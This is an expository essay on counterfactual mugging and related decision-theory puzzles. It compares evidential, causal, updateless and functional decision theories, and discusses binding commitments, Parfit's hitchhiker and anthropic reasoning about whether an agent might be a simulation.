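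An agent that took the chance to modify itself to rule out paying would be safe, because the researcher could predict this from its old code. But a CDT agent treats that prediction as independent of what it does now. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to give in, it believes the modification would make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million, and would pay $49 million to avoid it.

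An agent that follows EDT can see its choice to modify itself as evidence of what the researcher has concluded. *Disentangling four motivations* makes the corresponding point about Omega. It considers agents that resolve, once and for all, to act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act, and calls them "Son of CDT" or "Son of EDT" after the theory they followed when they resolved to do this. If Omega made its prediction before the resolution, Son of CDT doesn't pay, because the resolution can't have caused the prediction. Son of EDT can still pay, because the resolution is evidence of what Omega predicted.

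### After the coin shows tails

Suppose finally that nobody offers her an early choice. Omega uncovers the coin, which shows tails, and asks for the money. What she knows, the E in EDT's formula, now includes tails. With the case where the card reads "pays" written first in each line,

V(pay) = r × (−100) + (1 − r) × (−100) = −100

V(refuse) = (1 − r) × 0 + r × 0 = 0

The accuracy cancels out, so even a perfect Omega gives her no reason to pay. CDT agrees.

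| When she chooses | EDT: pay | EDT: refuse | CDT: pay | CDT: refuse | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega predicts (binding) | 5,000r − 50 | 5,000(1 − r) | 5,000r − 50 | 5,000(1 − r) | Both theories: pay if r > 0.505 |
| After the prediction, coin covered (binding) | 5,000r − 50 | 5,000(1 − r) | 5,000q − 50 | 5,000q | EDT: pay if r > 0.505; CDT: refuse |
| After she sees tails | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 | Both theories: refuse |

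Seeing the coin gives her no information about the card. The card still reads "pays" with probability *r* if she pays and 1 − *r* if she refuses. Her act is therefore still correlated with Omega's prediction, and EDT includes the correlation in its calculation. But the card affects what she gets only on heads, which she has ruled out, so the amount she ends up with no longer depends on what Omega wrote.

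A side bet illustrates this. Suppose a bystander has promised her a prize of *B* dollars if the card reads "pays", and that Omega knew this when it made its prediction. After she sees tails, paying is worth rB − 100 and refusing is worth (1 − r)B. With an accuracy of 90%, EDT now recommends paying Omega if the prize is more than $125. The bet gives her something to gain if the card reads "pays", but it doesn't make her act any stronger as evidence.

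The general condition has three parts. EDT recommends the costlier act when

[P(card reads "pays" | pay, E) − P(card reads "pays" | refuse, E)] × stake > cost

The stake is how much more she expects to receive if the card reads "pays" than if it reads "refuses", given what she knows. The difference in probability is 2r − 1 whether the coin is covered or she has seen tails. While the coin is covered, the stake is $5,000 and the expected cost is $50. Once she has seen tails, the stake is zero and the cost is $100. (In Newcomb's problem, where the card would read "one box" instead of "pays", the stake is $1,000,000 and the cost is $1,000.) An act can therefore be excellent evidence of what the card reads and still not give her enough reason to do it.

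Her stake in heads shrinks gradually as she becomes surer of tails. Suppose she glimpses the coin in poor light, assigns probability *t* to tails, and must commit to paying or refusing before she gets a better look. If Omega predicts perfectly, EDT recommends paying as long as 10,000(1 − *t*) is greater than 100*t*, which holds until she is just over 99% sure of tails. If Omega is 90% accurate, the limit is about 98.8%. EDT therefore recommends refusing only when she is nearly certain of tails, and Nesov makes her that certain by stipulating that Omega is always honest.

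Counterfactual mugging can be compared with a version of Newcomb's problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper devised, in which both boxes are transparent. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) uses this version to show what agents gain by committing themselves early. An agent who follows EDT takes both boxes once she sees what is in them. The predictor expects this, so she usually finds only the thousand dollars. If she can bind herself before she looks, she binds herself to take one box and will probably find a million dollars in it.

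EDT changes its advice when an agent sees into Newcomb's boxes, much as it does when she sees Omega's coin. Once she has seen into the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about the prediction, so a side bet on the prediction would give her no reason to choose differently. But seeing the coin leaves the prediction as uncertain as before, and her choice is still evidence about it, so such a bet could make her pay.

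An observation can also create a correlation that wasn't there before. Meacham discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet loses less. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. If she had committed to her bets before hearing any predictions, she would have chosen the Yankees and could expect to gain $7.

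Her bet is no evidence about who will win the game until the predictor speaks, when it becomes conclusive evidence about a result on which her money depends. Updating on the observation therefore gives her a reason to act under EDT that she didn't have before, whereas in counterfactual mugging updating removes one. In both cases she does worse on average than if she had committed herself before the observation.

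*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which compares decision theories using diagrams of causal influence, finds that an agent who sees tails will act as she would have bound herself to act beforehand only if she chooses a rule for deciding instead of a single decision and stops conditioning on what she has observed.

Either change alone would leave her refusing. If she evaluates the rule "pay on tails" but takes into account that the coin landed tails, the rule is still worth −$100. If she ignores how the coin landed but still evaluates the single act of paying, she runs into the fact that Omega asks for the money only on tails, so supposing that she pays means supposing that the coin landed tails. A binding choice made while the coin is covered avoids both problems, because it settles what she would do on tails without implying that the coin landed tails.

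### Promises and binding commitments

All this explains why "asked in advance" has to mean that her answer settles what she will do. Suppose that Omega asks her before the toss whether she would pay, and that she can only say yes or no. She follows EDT and knows that she will still follow it after seeing tails, so she can foresee that she will refuse whatever she says now. Omega is predicting what she will do, and can foresee this too. On heads she gets the $10,000 only if Omega makes a mistake, so

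V(say yes) = V(say no) = 5,000(1 − r)

With a perfect Omega, both answers are worth nothing. Under EDT she may say yes, but she has no reason to. Alice has the same problem if she merely promises Bob never to show a card. He knows she will show her next low card, so he still assumes a hidden card is high, and she still loses 50 cents on average.

Meacham distinguishes two senses in which an agent might be able to bind herself. She might have an extra act that leads directly to the outcome a given plan would have had, or she might have the willpower to always carry out her plans. An agent who follows EDT at every step needs the extra act. Willpower doesn't help her, because carrying out a plan to pay after seeing tails would mean departing from EDT.

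A contract that makes refusal expensive would also work. Nesov mentions an agreement with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if she refuses Omega. After tails, she would choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so she would pay under either EDT or CDT. Any penalty above $100 is enough, and since she never incurs it, the contract is worth as much to her as a binding commitment. A promise can sometimes work for the same reason, if she would mind breaking it more than losing $100.

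An EDT agent expects 5,000r − 50 if she can bind herself and 5,000(1 − r) if she can't, so the ability to bind herself is worth the difference to her. If Omega is 90% accurate, she would pay up to $3,950 for it at any time before she sees the coin. A CDT agent would pay the same amount before Omega makes its prediction, but nothing afterwards.

Philosophers disagree about whether this willingness to buy a commitment excuses EDT for refusing when no commitment is available. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that if a decision theory leads to trouble only for agents who can't bind themselves, the trouble lies in that inability and not in the theory. Meacham disagrees because an agent with extra acts to choose from faces a different decision problem, so the claim that she would have done well with a binding act is about a different situation. He would accept the excuse if no decision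 rule could do better without binding, but some rules can, including rules on which she does whatever she would have bound herself to do.

Meacham's objection is sound, and it also weakens the charge that EDT contradicts itself. EDT recommends that an agent commit to paying before she sees the coin and refuse to pay afterwards, but an agent who can commit normally doesn't face the later choice, because her commitment has already settled whether she pays. Whether refusing is a mistake for someone who never had the chance to commit is a separate question.

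### When Omega asks on both faces

If EDT refuses after tails only because the stake has gone, it should behave differently in a problem where the stake remains. Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently came up with such a problem, now known as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. If Omega is perfect and the coin shows heads, the possibilities are these:

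| | She would have paid on tails | She would have refused on tails |
|---|---|---|
| She pays on heads | $9,900 | −$100 |
| She refuses on heads | $10,000 | $0 |

In effect, Omega is running two counterfactual muggings on one toss, with the faces reversed in the second. Someone who always pays makes $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, and someone who never pays makes nothing. Someone who pays on only one face makes $10,000 half the time and loses $100 the other half, an average of $4,950. CDT recommends refusing, because someone's paying on heads doesn't affect what they would have done on tails.

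For EDT, let *a* be the probability that she would have paid on tails given that she pays on heads, and *b* the same probability given that she refuses on heads. Then paying is worth 10,000*a* − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000*b*. EDT recommends paying if *a* − *b* > 0.01, that is, if paying on the face she sees raises the probability that she would pay on the other by more than one percentage point. If Omega has accuracy *r* on either face, the condition becomes (2*r* − 1)(*a* − *b*) > 0.01, so at 90% accuracy the gap has to exceed 1.25 percentage points. The evidence still has value after she has seen the coin because she can actually receive the $10,000.

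Omega's accuracy doesn't make *a* larger than *b*. In Nesov's problem, Omega predicts the response she is now choosing, so its accuracy is enough to make her choice evidence about the prediction. The prediction in Leong's problem is about what she would have done in a situation that didn't arise. If she had tossed two coins of her own beforehand, one to decide her response to heads and the other her response to tails, Omega could know both results and predict her perfectly, but her paying on heads would be no evidence that she would have paid on tails. Any link between the two responses has to come from the way she makes decisions.

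People disagree about whether an agent who updates on the coin would pay. Leong and cousin_it assumed that she wouldn't. They argued that an agent who cares only about the world she is in gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, while one who also cares about her counterfactual self gets $9,900 either way. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts. Other forum users replied that even an agent who follows EDT would pay, because her response to one face is strongly correlated with her response to the other. One compared her to two copies of the same person playing a prisoner's dilemma in rooms with differently coloured walls, and argued that the face of the coin should no more affect her decision than the colour of the walls should affect theirs.

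Leong had already pointed out, correctly, that the two versions of the agent see different things, so their acts aren't logically linked. But EDT doesn't need a logical link. It only needs her act to change the probability of the other version's act by a little more than one percentage point, and someone who works through the problem on heads will usually think it very likely that she would have gone through the same steps on tails. The critics seem right about most agents, and also right that this gives her no reason to pay in Nesov's problem. After tails in that problem, she doesn't stand to receive any money, whereas in Leong's she is paying for money that she herself stands to receive.

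Leong came to accept much of the criticism. An agent might understand her own reasoning well enough to know that she would make the same choice on heads and tails, without yet knowing which choice. He suggested breaking the symmetry by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that a consistent agent needn't give the same answer to both requests. This changes very little for EDT. On tails, paying must now raise the agent's probability of getting the $10,000 by more than two percentage points, and few people who would pay $100 for a good chance of $10,000 would refuse to pay $200.

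A bigger difference in price would matter more. Suppose Omega asks for $9,000 on tails, so that she needs a link of more than 90 points to pay there. If she is sure she would refuse, paying $100 on heads is no evidence that she would have paid $9,000 on tails, so she refuses on heads as well. She then makes nothing either way, while an agent who had bound herself to pay on both faces would make $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails.

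## Whether EDT should keep to the policy it would have chosen

While the coin is covered, an agent who follows EDT would commit to paying Omega, but she refuses once she sees tails. Changing her mind is not a fault in itself, because people ought to respond to what they learn. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but who tasted both, found that she prefers hummus, and so should obviously choose hummus.

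But she hasn't abandoned a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation she might be in. As the decision theorist Abram Demski points out in a reply to MacAskill, her best policy was always to eat whichever sandwich she turned out to like. By contrast, the best policy for the agent facing Omega, before the toss, was to pay if the coin landed tails.

In most problems, the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each thing the agent might observe, and each term depends only on what the policy prescribes for that observation. The best policy then consists of the best act for each observation, so an agent loses nothing by choosing after she observes. In counterfactual mugging, the heads term also depends on what the policy prescribes for tails. If Omega predicts perfectly, switching from "refuse on tails" to "pay on tails" takes $50 off the tails term and adds $5,000 to the heads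 term. An agent who follows EDT stops counting the heads term once she sees tails.

This makes EDT fail a test that the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in 1982, whether a decision rule would recommend itself. Meacham makes the test precise by asking whether the choices of someone who follows the rule are among those that the rule ranks best in advance. He sets aside agents who expect to forget, to want different things later or to stray from the rule, since they have ordinary reasons to distrust their later choices. EDT still fails when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and it fails in counterfactual mugging for a similar reason. The agent knows that she will update correctly, want the same money and follow EDT, but she would still rather be someone who pays. Meacham takes such failures as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another rule.

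### The argument for paying

The case for paying after tails has three premises:

1. By the probabilities that applied before the toss, paying on tails was the best policy.
2. Nothing has changed since then except that the agent has learned which branch she is in, that is, which way the coin landed.
3. People should act as they would have wished to bind themselves to act.

The arithmetic behind the claim that paying was the best policy is correct, but Nesov's agent learns the rules and the result at the same time, so she never held the "earlier" probabilities. So the premise must be about what she would have believed if she had known the rules but not the result. That may be easy to work out for a coin toss, but is much harder in other cases.

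Someone who refuses can also say that "which branch she is in" is an enormous exception. When she learned it, her chance of getting $10,000 fell from one half to zero. Before the toss, she wanted money whether the coin landed heads or tails, because either could happen. Defenders of paying answer that she still wants what she wanted then, but she now knows how the coin landed.

Being unselfish doesn't give her a reason to pay. If she meant to give all her winnings to charity, paying on tails would leave the charity $100 poorer. To have a reason, she would need to care about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. An agent could care about that, but EDT doesn't require it.

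One objection to the third premise is that she never made a commitment. If it would have been sensible for a homeowner to buy insurance, but he didn't and the house never burned down, he doesn't now owe the insurer a premium. The comparison is a little unfair, because an insurer pays only people who bought a policy, whereas Omega would have paid anyone it expected to hand over the $100, with or without a contract. Still, this only explains why it is good to be someone who pays. Acting as if she had committed herself to paying after tails just loses her $100, whereas in Newcomb's problem an agent who acts as if she had committed herself to one box will probably find a million dollars in it.

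Even a real commitment may not give her a reason to pay. *Resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009) discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone can earn a fortune by intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not they then drink it. They could try to form the intention by promising themselves to drink it, but it is doubtful whether such a promise can bind, because the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. *Making Up One's Self* (2002), a Harvard dissertation on agency, denies that past decisions control later conduct at all. On its account, a commitment determines what people do only if they renew it when the time comes.

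If that is right, an agent who resolved to pay must decide again when Omega asks for the money, and EDT then recommends refusing. But this also weakens the objection that an agent never committed to paying. If a past resolution gives an agent no reason to pay, agents with and without one are in the same position, so the lack of a resolution can't justify refusing. Only a commitment that changes the agent's options or their outcomes, such as a contract with a penalty, would make a difference.

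A defender of the third premise can also recommend making the commitment now. The July 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes a single general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Anyone who has read about counterfactual mugging can adopt it before meeting Omega. The essay describes keeping the resolution as a kind of loyalty to one's past self, and doesn't insist that paying is rational. Its author offers this as a more palatable way of putting the view, but ultimately prefers the usual one. The essay concedes that whether people could keep such a resolution with their lives at stake is an empirical question.

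An agent who follows EDT can endorse adopting the resolution, because today it is good news to be someone who will pay in future muggings. It doesn't follow that an agent who never adopted it should pay. That conclusion also requires the third premise as a further principle of rational choice, and the fact that she would have liked to be bound doesn't establish it.

### Updateless EDT

Someone who does accept the principle can build it into the theory. Let π be a policy, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and let P₀ be the prior, her probabilities before any of those observations. Updateless EDT selects the policy with the highest value of

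W(π) = Σₒ P₀(o | π) · U(o)

and the agent then does whatever that policy prescribes for what she observes.

This is EDT's ordinary formula, except that it evaluates a policy instead of an act and uses the prior instead of probabilities conditional on E, which includes the fact that the coin landed tails. The agent still knows that fact, but she uses it only to find the part of the policy that applies to her, not to decide which policy is best. For counterfactual mugging, W gives the same values as a binding choice made before the toss, so she pays whenever Omega's accuracy is above 0.505.

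The formula is still evidential because it conditions the probability of each outcome on the policy. If she has a policy of paying, Omega is more likely to have predicted payment, even if it made the prediction before the time the prior dates from. Updateless CDT would hold the probability of such an early prediction fixed and refuse to pay. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* accordingly treats the choice between EDT and CDT as separate from the choice of whether to update.

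Dropping the update also changes EDT's answer to Soares and Fallenstein's researcher, who writes to a stock-trading agent about a possible scandal. Ordinary EDT pays the $100 million once the message arrives. From before the message, when the $150 million scandal has a probability of only 0.4%, the two policies have these values, in millions of dollars:

W(pay) = 0.996 × (−100) + 0.004 × (−150) = −100.2

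W(refuse) = 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × (−150) = −0.6

A policy of paying doesn't make a scandal less likely. It only ensures that the agent gets the message, and pays, whenever there is no scandal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who finds EDT attractive in other ways, regards a similar case about termites as the most worrying objection to it. He sees EDT's answer in that case as a reason to choose policies instead of acts.

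Updateless EDT still faces some objections about correlations. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory in which an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. This theory counts the link between her choice and a predictor who modelled her reasoning, but ignores a link that comes only from a common cause, such as the smoker's gene. Updateless EDT counts any correlation between policy and outcome that the prior contains. If people with a policy of smoking are more likely to have the gene, updateless EDT may still recommend giving up smoking, unless something like the tickle defence applies.

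### Guaranteed Payoffs and Parfit's hitchhiker

MacAskill thinks that no acceptable theory can recommend paying after tails. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each option's utility should choose the option with the highest utility. After tails, the agent may still not know what Omega predicted, but the prediction no longer affects her money, so by this principle she should refuse. Updateless EDT violates the principle, but ordinary EDT satisfies it, because when E settles the payoff of every act, the value of each act is its payoff.

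MacAskill's own example, aimed at Yudkowsky and Soares, has much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. EDT and CDT both recommend Right, since the agent can see the bomb. (MacAskill doesn't specify whether the predictor considered an agent who sees a bomb; *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* adds that she did.)

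Updateless EDT recommends taking Left, provided that the agent values avoiding this death at less than $100 trillion trillion. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she almost certainly finds no bomb and saves the $100 she would almost certainly have to pay if her policy were to take Right on seeing one. Demski defends this result. He thinks we should consider how agents come to face the problem and judge a policy by all the situations that process might put them in, and a policy of taking Left leads to the bomb only once in a trillion trillion times.

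That is a good reason to choose the policy beforehand, but it is hard to see why it should persuade someone who is looking at the bomb. The chance of a mistake was worth accepting when it was small, but she now knows that the mistake has happened.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes breaking the principle look much more reasonable. Someone is dying in the desert with no cash. A selfish driver, who is very good at predicting people, will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will withdraw $10,000 there and give it to him. Once they arrive, he can't make her pay. Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 to her and that he predicts correctly 99% of the time, whichever policy she has. Then

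W(pay) = 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 10,000) = $980,100

W(refuse) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

In the city, though, she is already safe. Paying leaves her with $990,000 and refusing with $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. Knowing this, the driver will usually leave such an agent in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares consider their theory better in this respect because its followers get the ride without first binding themselves to pay.

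Carlsmith accepts that Guaranteed Payoffs sounds right in the abstract, but says he would be happy to pay the driver. If he could, he would strap a bomb to his arm in the desert, set to go off if he didn't pay. He would rather learn to keep commitments than depend on having a bomb. He also suspects that the remaining disagreement is largely about words. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays, and that someone who can commit to paying should do so. They disagree about whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition.

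MacAskill prefers the second description. He suggests assessing acts, rules and kinds of character separately, each by its expected utility. He develops this for CDT, but a follower of EDT could also say that refusing to pay is the right act in the city, even though it is right to be disposed to pay. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that this doesn't help after the coin has landed tails in counterfactual mugging. Anyone who updates on tails before assessing the dispositions will see no benefit in being disposed to pay Omega either.

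The dispute is not entirely verbal, since a person at the cash machine must either pay or not. Carlsmith's point about the bomb explains why the skill of keeping commitments is worth acquiring, but not why someone who lacks it should pay. She may also have other reasons to pay, since the driver saved her life and she may feel that she owes him or has promised him the money. Carlsmith suggests removing these reasons by replacing the driver with a machine that saves her because it predicts she will burn the money, and that destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine. Even then, she has benefited from the machine's prediction. In counterfactual mugging, the agent whom Omega asks for money has had no benefit.

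Carlsmith adds that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem have less reason than they think to insist on Guaranteed Payoffs. The usual argument for taking both boxes is that anyone who could see inside would take both, so one-boxers already resist the intuition behind the principle. This may trouble someone who takes one box because they would have committed to doing so, but it shouldn't trouble a follower of EDT, who takes one box only while her choice is evidence about what is inside.

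### Which earlier standpoint?

Anyone who adopts updateless EDT has to say which probabilities P₀ stands for. In the hitchhiker case, the agent's probabilities in the desert seem a natural choice, but Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't go back further. From an earlier standpoint, she might want to commit to refusing such lifts, to discourage her younger self from foolish trips into the desert. Going back to childhood could mean relying on the beliefs of a religion she has since rejected. There may also be no time in her life when she knew what the problem requires her to remember but did not yet know what it requires her to ignore.

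Her choice of standpoint can decide whether she pays. Let *h* be its probability for the branch on which Omega gives out the reward. If Omega predicts perfectly, paying is the better policy when

h × reward > (1 − h) × payment

For a reward of $10,000 and a payment of $100, *h* must be above about 0.0099. Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so heads would already have a probability of zero from a standpoint that included every detail of the coin and the toss. An agent who judged policies from that standpoint would refuse to pay, so P₀ has to leave those details out if she is to pay.

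Carlsmith's version of the mugging replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega doesn't yet know whether the *X*-th digit is odd or even. If it is odd, Omega will ask for $1,000. If it is even, Omega will pay $1,000,000 to an agent it predicts would have handed over the $1,000 had the digit been odd. Omega then works out the digit, finds it is odd, and asks for the money.

To someone who has no idea what the digit is, a policy of paying looks excellent:

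0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Someone who knows that the digit is odd expects only to lose $1,000 by paying. But the digit could never have been even, and the standard rules of probability give every truth of logic and arithmetic a probability of 1. Under those rules, odd has a probability of 1 even for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. Updateless EDT can therefore recommend paying only if P₀ breaks the rules by giving even a probability above 0, and the formula for updateless EDT doesn't specify how to assign such probabilities.

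If Omega picked *X* at random, the agent could avoid this by reasoning from the standpoint she had before she knew which digit it had picked. From there, she could be certain of every digit of pi and still think Omega about as likely to have picked an even digit as an odd one. But if *X* was fixed from the start, only uncertainty about arithmetic is left. Nearly everyone would refuse to pay over the first digit, 3, because it is hard to take seriously a standpoint from which the agent knows about Omega but not how pi begins. Not knowing the billionth digit seems natural. In between are digits that the agent may have memorized at school, and it isn't obvious whether she should ignore that knowledge.

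Carlsmith thinks these questions make the theory's advice very uncertain, and potentially dangerous. Guaranteed Payoffs at least stops an agent from doing something she knows is worse for her. If she abandons that principle, a badly chosen standpoint could require her to sacrifice almost anything for the sake of possibilities she knows aren't real.

One fairly definite answer is to use the probabilities that the agent has when she adopts the rule. She would then pay when the result depends on digits she didn't know at that moment, and refuse when it depends on digits she did know. This fits the case for adopting the rule, since she uses those same probabilities to judge that it will do well. It also means that she will pay only if she adopts the rule before she learns the result. If she first considers it when Omega is already showing her tails, her prior already takes that result into account,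 and updateless EDT recommends that she keep her $100.

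## When the prediction is a simulation that you might be

An agent who follows EDT refuses to pay after tails because she is certain that the coin landed tails. So far she has also been certain that she is the real person. If Omega predicts by simulating her, she may not be entitled to be certain of either. To find out what she would do on tails, Omega has to tell a simulated version of her that the coin landed tails and then ask for $100. It needs the answer only if the real coin landed heads. So someone who hears "tails" could be the real agent after tails, or a simulation that Omega is running after heads.

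If she is the simulation, her paying may be what earns the real agent $10,000. Let *h* be her probability that the coin landed heads, given everything she knows, including that she has heard "tails". Suppose that the real and simulated agents always act alike, and that both want the real one to have money. If the coin landed heads, she must be the simulation, and Omega will hand over the $10,000 if she pays. If it landed tails, the real agent will lose $100 if she pays. So

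V(pay) = 10,000h − 100(1 − h)

V(refuse) = 0

Paying is better when *h* is more than 1/101, or just under 1%. The threshold was the same for the agent who glimpsed the coin in poor light, but a clear look doesn't remove this doubt, because a simulated agent would also seem to get a clear look.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, says that this kind of uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless". The agent still updates on everything she learns, unlike an agent who follows updateless EDT, but she learns less from hearing "tails" than she would if she knew she was real.

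The argument for paying has three premises:

1. The simulation has experiences, so there is someone in its position whom the agent might be.
2. The simulation can't tell that it isn't the real agent.
3. The simulation cares about the real agent's money.

### Does the simulation have experiences?

Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person's thoughts is conscious, because he accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how something works and not on what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism might think that the simulation gives the right answers but has no experiences, which would make it what philosophers call a zombie. The agent knows that she has experiences, so she would then know that she isn't the simulation. She would be sure that the coin landed tails and would refuse to pay.

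Omega might also predict well without simulating her in much detail. A close friend could probably guess whether she would hand over $100, and nobody would think she might be a thought in her friend's head. Even a detailed simulation might not predict everyone. As Neal points out, quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state, and a rougher copy might not always be accurate enough. A program running on an ordinary computer would be much easier to copy exactly.

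Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) that literal simulation may be unnecessary. If only behaviour matters, perhaps an agent should treat any prediction that is sure to match her act as a copy of herself. This is a much stronger assumption than functionalism. She would have to take seriously that she might be a conclusion Omega has reached, even if nothing in Omega's reasoning has the experience of hearing "tails".

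### Could it tell that it was a simulation?

Omega has a good reason to prevent a simulated agent from learning that she is simulated. Carlsmith imagines that the simulated agent in Newcomb's problem reads on the wall that she is the simulation. She can take one box so that Omega fills it, and the real agent, who knows that she is real, can then take both and leave with $1,001,000. Omega's prediction would be wrong. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, a simulation that knew it was a simulation could pay while the real agent refused.

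Nesov's stipulation that Omega is always honest is harder to reconcile with the simulation argument. After heads, Omega has to make the simulated agent believe that the coin landed tails. If its honesty extends to simulated people, hearing "tails" proves that the coin landed tails, and EDT refuses to pay. If it is honest only with real people, an agent who might be simulated can't rely on what it tells her. Omega could avoid lying by saying, "Either the coin landed tails or I am simulating you", but that tells her less than Nesov's Omega does. So the simulation argument applies to a similar problem in which the agent can't be sure of tails, and doesn't show that EDT pays in the problem Nesov stated.

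In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that even the real one of two agents with identical experiences shouldn't conclude from her memories that she is real. In his example, Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of his base, and Dup's experiences match his at every moment. If Dup doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture Dup. Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should now consider it as likely as not that he is Dup, because he knows that Dup has the same memories of growing up as Dr. Evil, and that he should therefore surrender.

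To show that the probabilities should be equal, Elga uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The coin doesn't affect the duplication, and Al and his duplicate wake up unable to tell which of them they are. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. It is still 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
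3. It is still 10% on the supposition that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and the coin landed tails.

The second claim implies that "heads and I am Al" is one-ninth as probable as "tails and I am Al". The third implies that it is also one-ninth as probable as "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, at 45% each, and the two heads possibilities have 5% each. So Al should think it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate.

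The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up knew that someone would wake with exactly these memories however the coin landed, so he learns nothing about the coin from waking up.

Elga's principle of indifference applies only to people in the same possible world. He rejects the stronger principle that an agent should give equal probability to every situation that would feel the same to her, because it would require everyone to give a probability of one half to being a brain in a vat. Under his principle, if the coin landed tails and Omega ran a simulation anyway, the agent should divide her probability equally between being real and being simulated. But a real agent after tails and a simulated agent after heads are in different possible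 worlds, so the principle doesn't determine how she should divide her probability between them. Elga's reasoning about his variant is more helpful here. If Omega simulates only after heads, exactly one person hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, so by the same reasoning hearing it gives her no evidence about the coin, and *h* is 1/2.

### How likely is heads?

Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of people in your situation depends on facts you are unsure of. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) describes three rules. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent weights each possible world by the number of people in it who have her evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random member of some reference class, so she weights each world by the share of that class who have her evidence. The third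 rule is SSA with a minimal reference class, which includes only people with exactly her evidence. The share is then 100% in every world that contains such people, so she just rules out the worlds that contain none.

Suppose that Omega runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads. On heads, the simulated agent hears "tails" and the real one learns that the coin landed heads. On tails there is only the real agent, who hears "tails". The number of people who hear "tails" is therefore one on either face, and SIA gives *h* = 1/2. Minimal-class SSA gives the same answer, because neither world is ruled out. If the reference class is everyone in the story, half its members hear "tails" on heads and all of them do on tails, so

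h = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

Now suppose that Omega runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands, as it would if it made its prediction before the toss. On tails, both the real and the simulated agent now hear "tails". Under SIA, *h* = 1/3, because one person hears "tails" on heads and two do on tails. Under minimal-class SSA, the number of people who hear "tails" doesn't matter, so *h* stays at 1/2. Under SSA with everyone in the story as the reference class, *h* is still 1/3, because half of the people hear "tails" on heads and all of them do on tails.

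The table shows how much better it is to pay than to refuse, assuming that the simulation is perfect:

| | *h* | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation only on heads** | | | |
| SIA | 1/2 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Minimal-class SSA | 1/2 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| SSA over everyone in the story | 1/3 | $3,267 | $3,267 |
| **Simulation on either face** | | | |
| SIA | 1/3 | $3,267 | $3,300 |
| Minimal-class SSA | 1/2 | $4,950 | $4,975 |
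| SSA over everyone in the story | 1/3 | $3,267 | $3,300 |

Every value of *h* is far above 1/101, so an EDT agent pays in every case. A CDT agent also pays, because a simulated agent's act affects what Omega does. If she is the simulation and the coin landed heads, paying causes the real agent to get $10,000. If she is real, paying causes her to lose $100.

When Omega simulates the agent only on heads, the two theories agree on the exact dollar value of paying, and EDT needs no correlation between the real and simulated agents to reach it. Her act is Omega's prediction if the coin landed heads and the real agent's choice if it landed tails. EDT's advice changes because she is unsure how the coin landed. The simulation has to be good enough to leave her unsure which agent she is, but beyond that its accuracy doesn't affect the value of paying.

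The correlation between the simulated and real agents' choices matters only if Omega also simulates on tails. In that case, a simulated agent who pays has evidence that the real agent will lose $100. EDT counts this loss, whereas CDT ignores it because the simulated agent doesn't cause it. The correlation therefore makes EDT slightly less favourable to paying than CDT.

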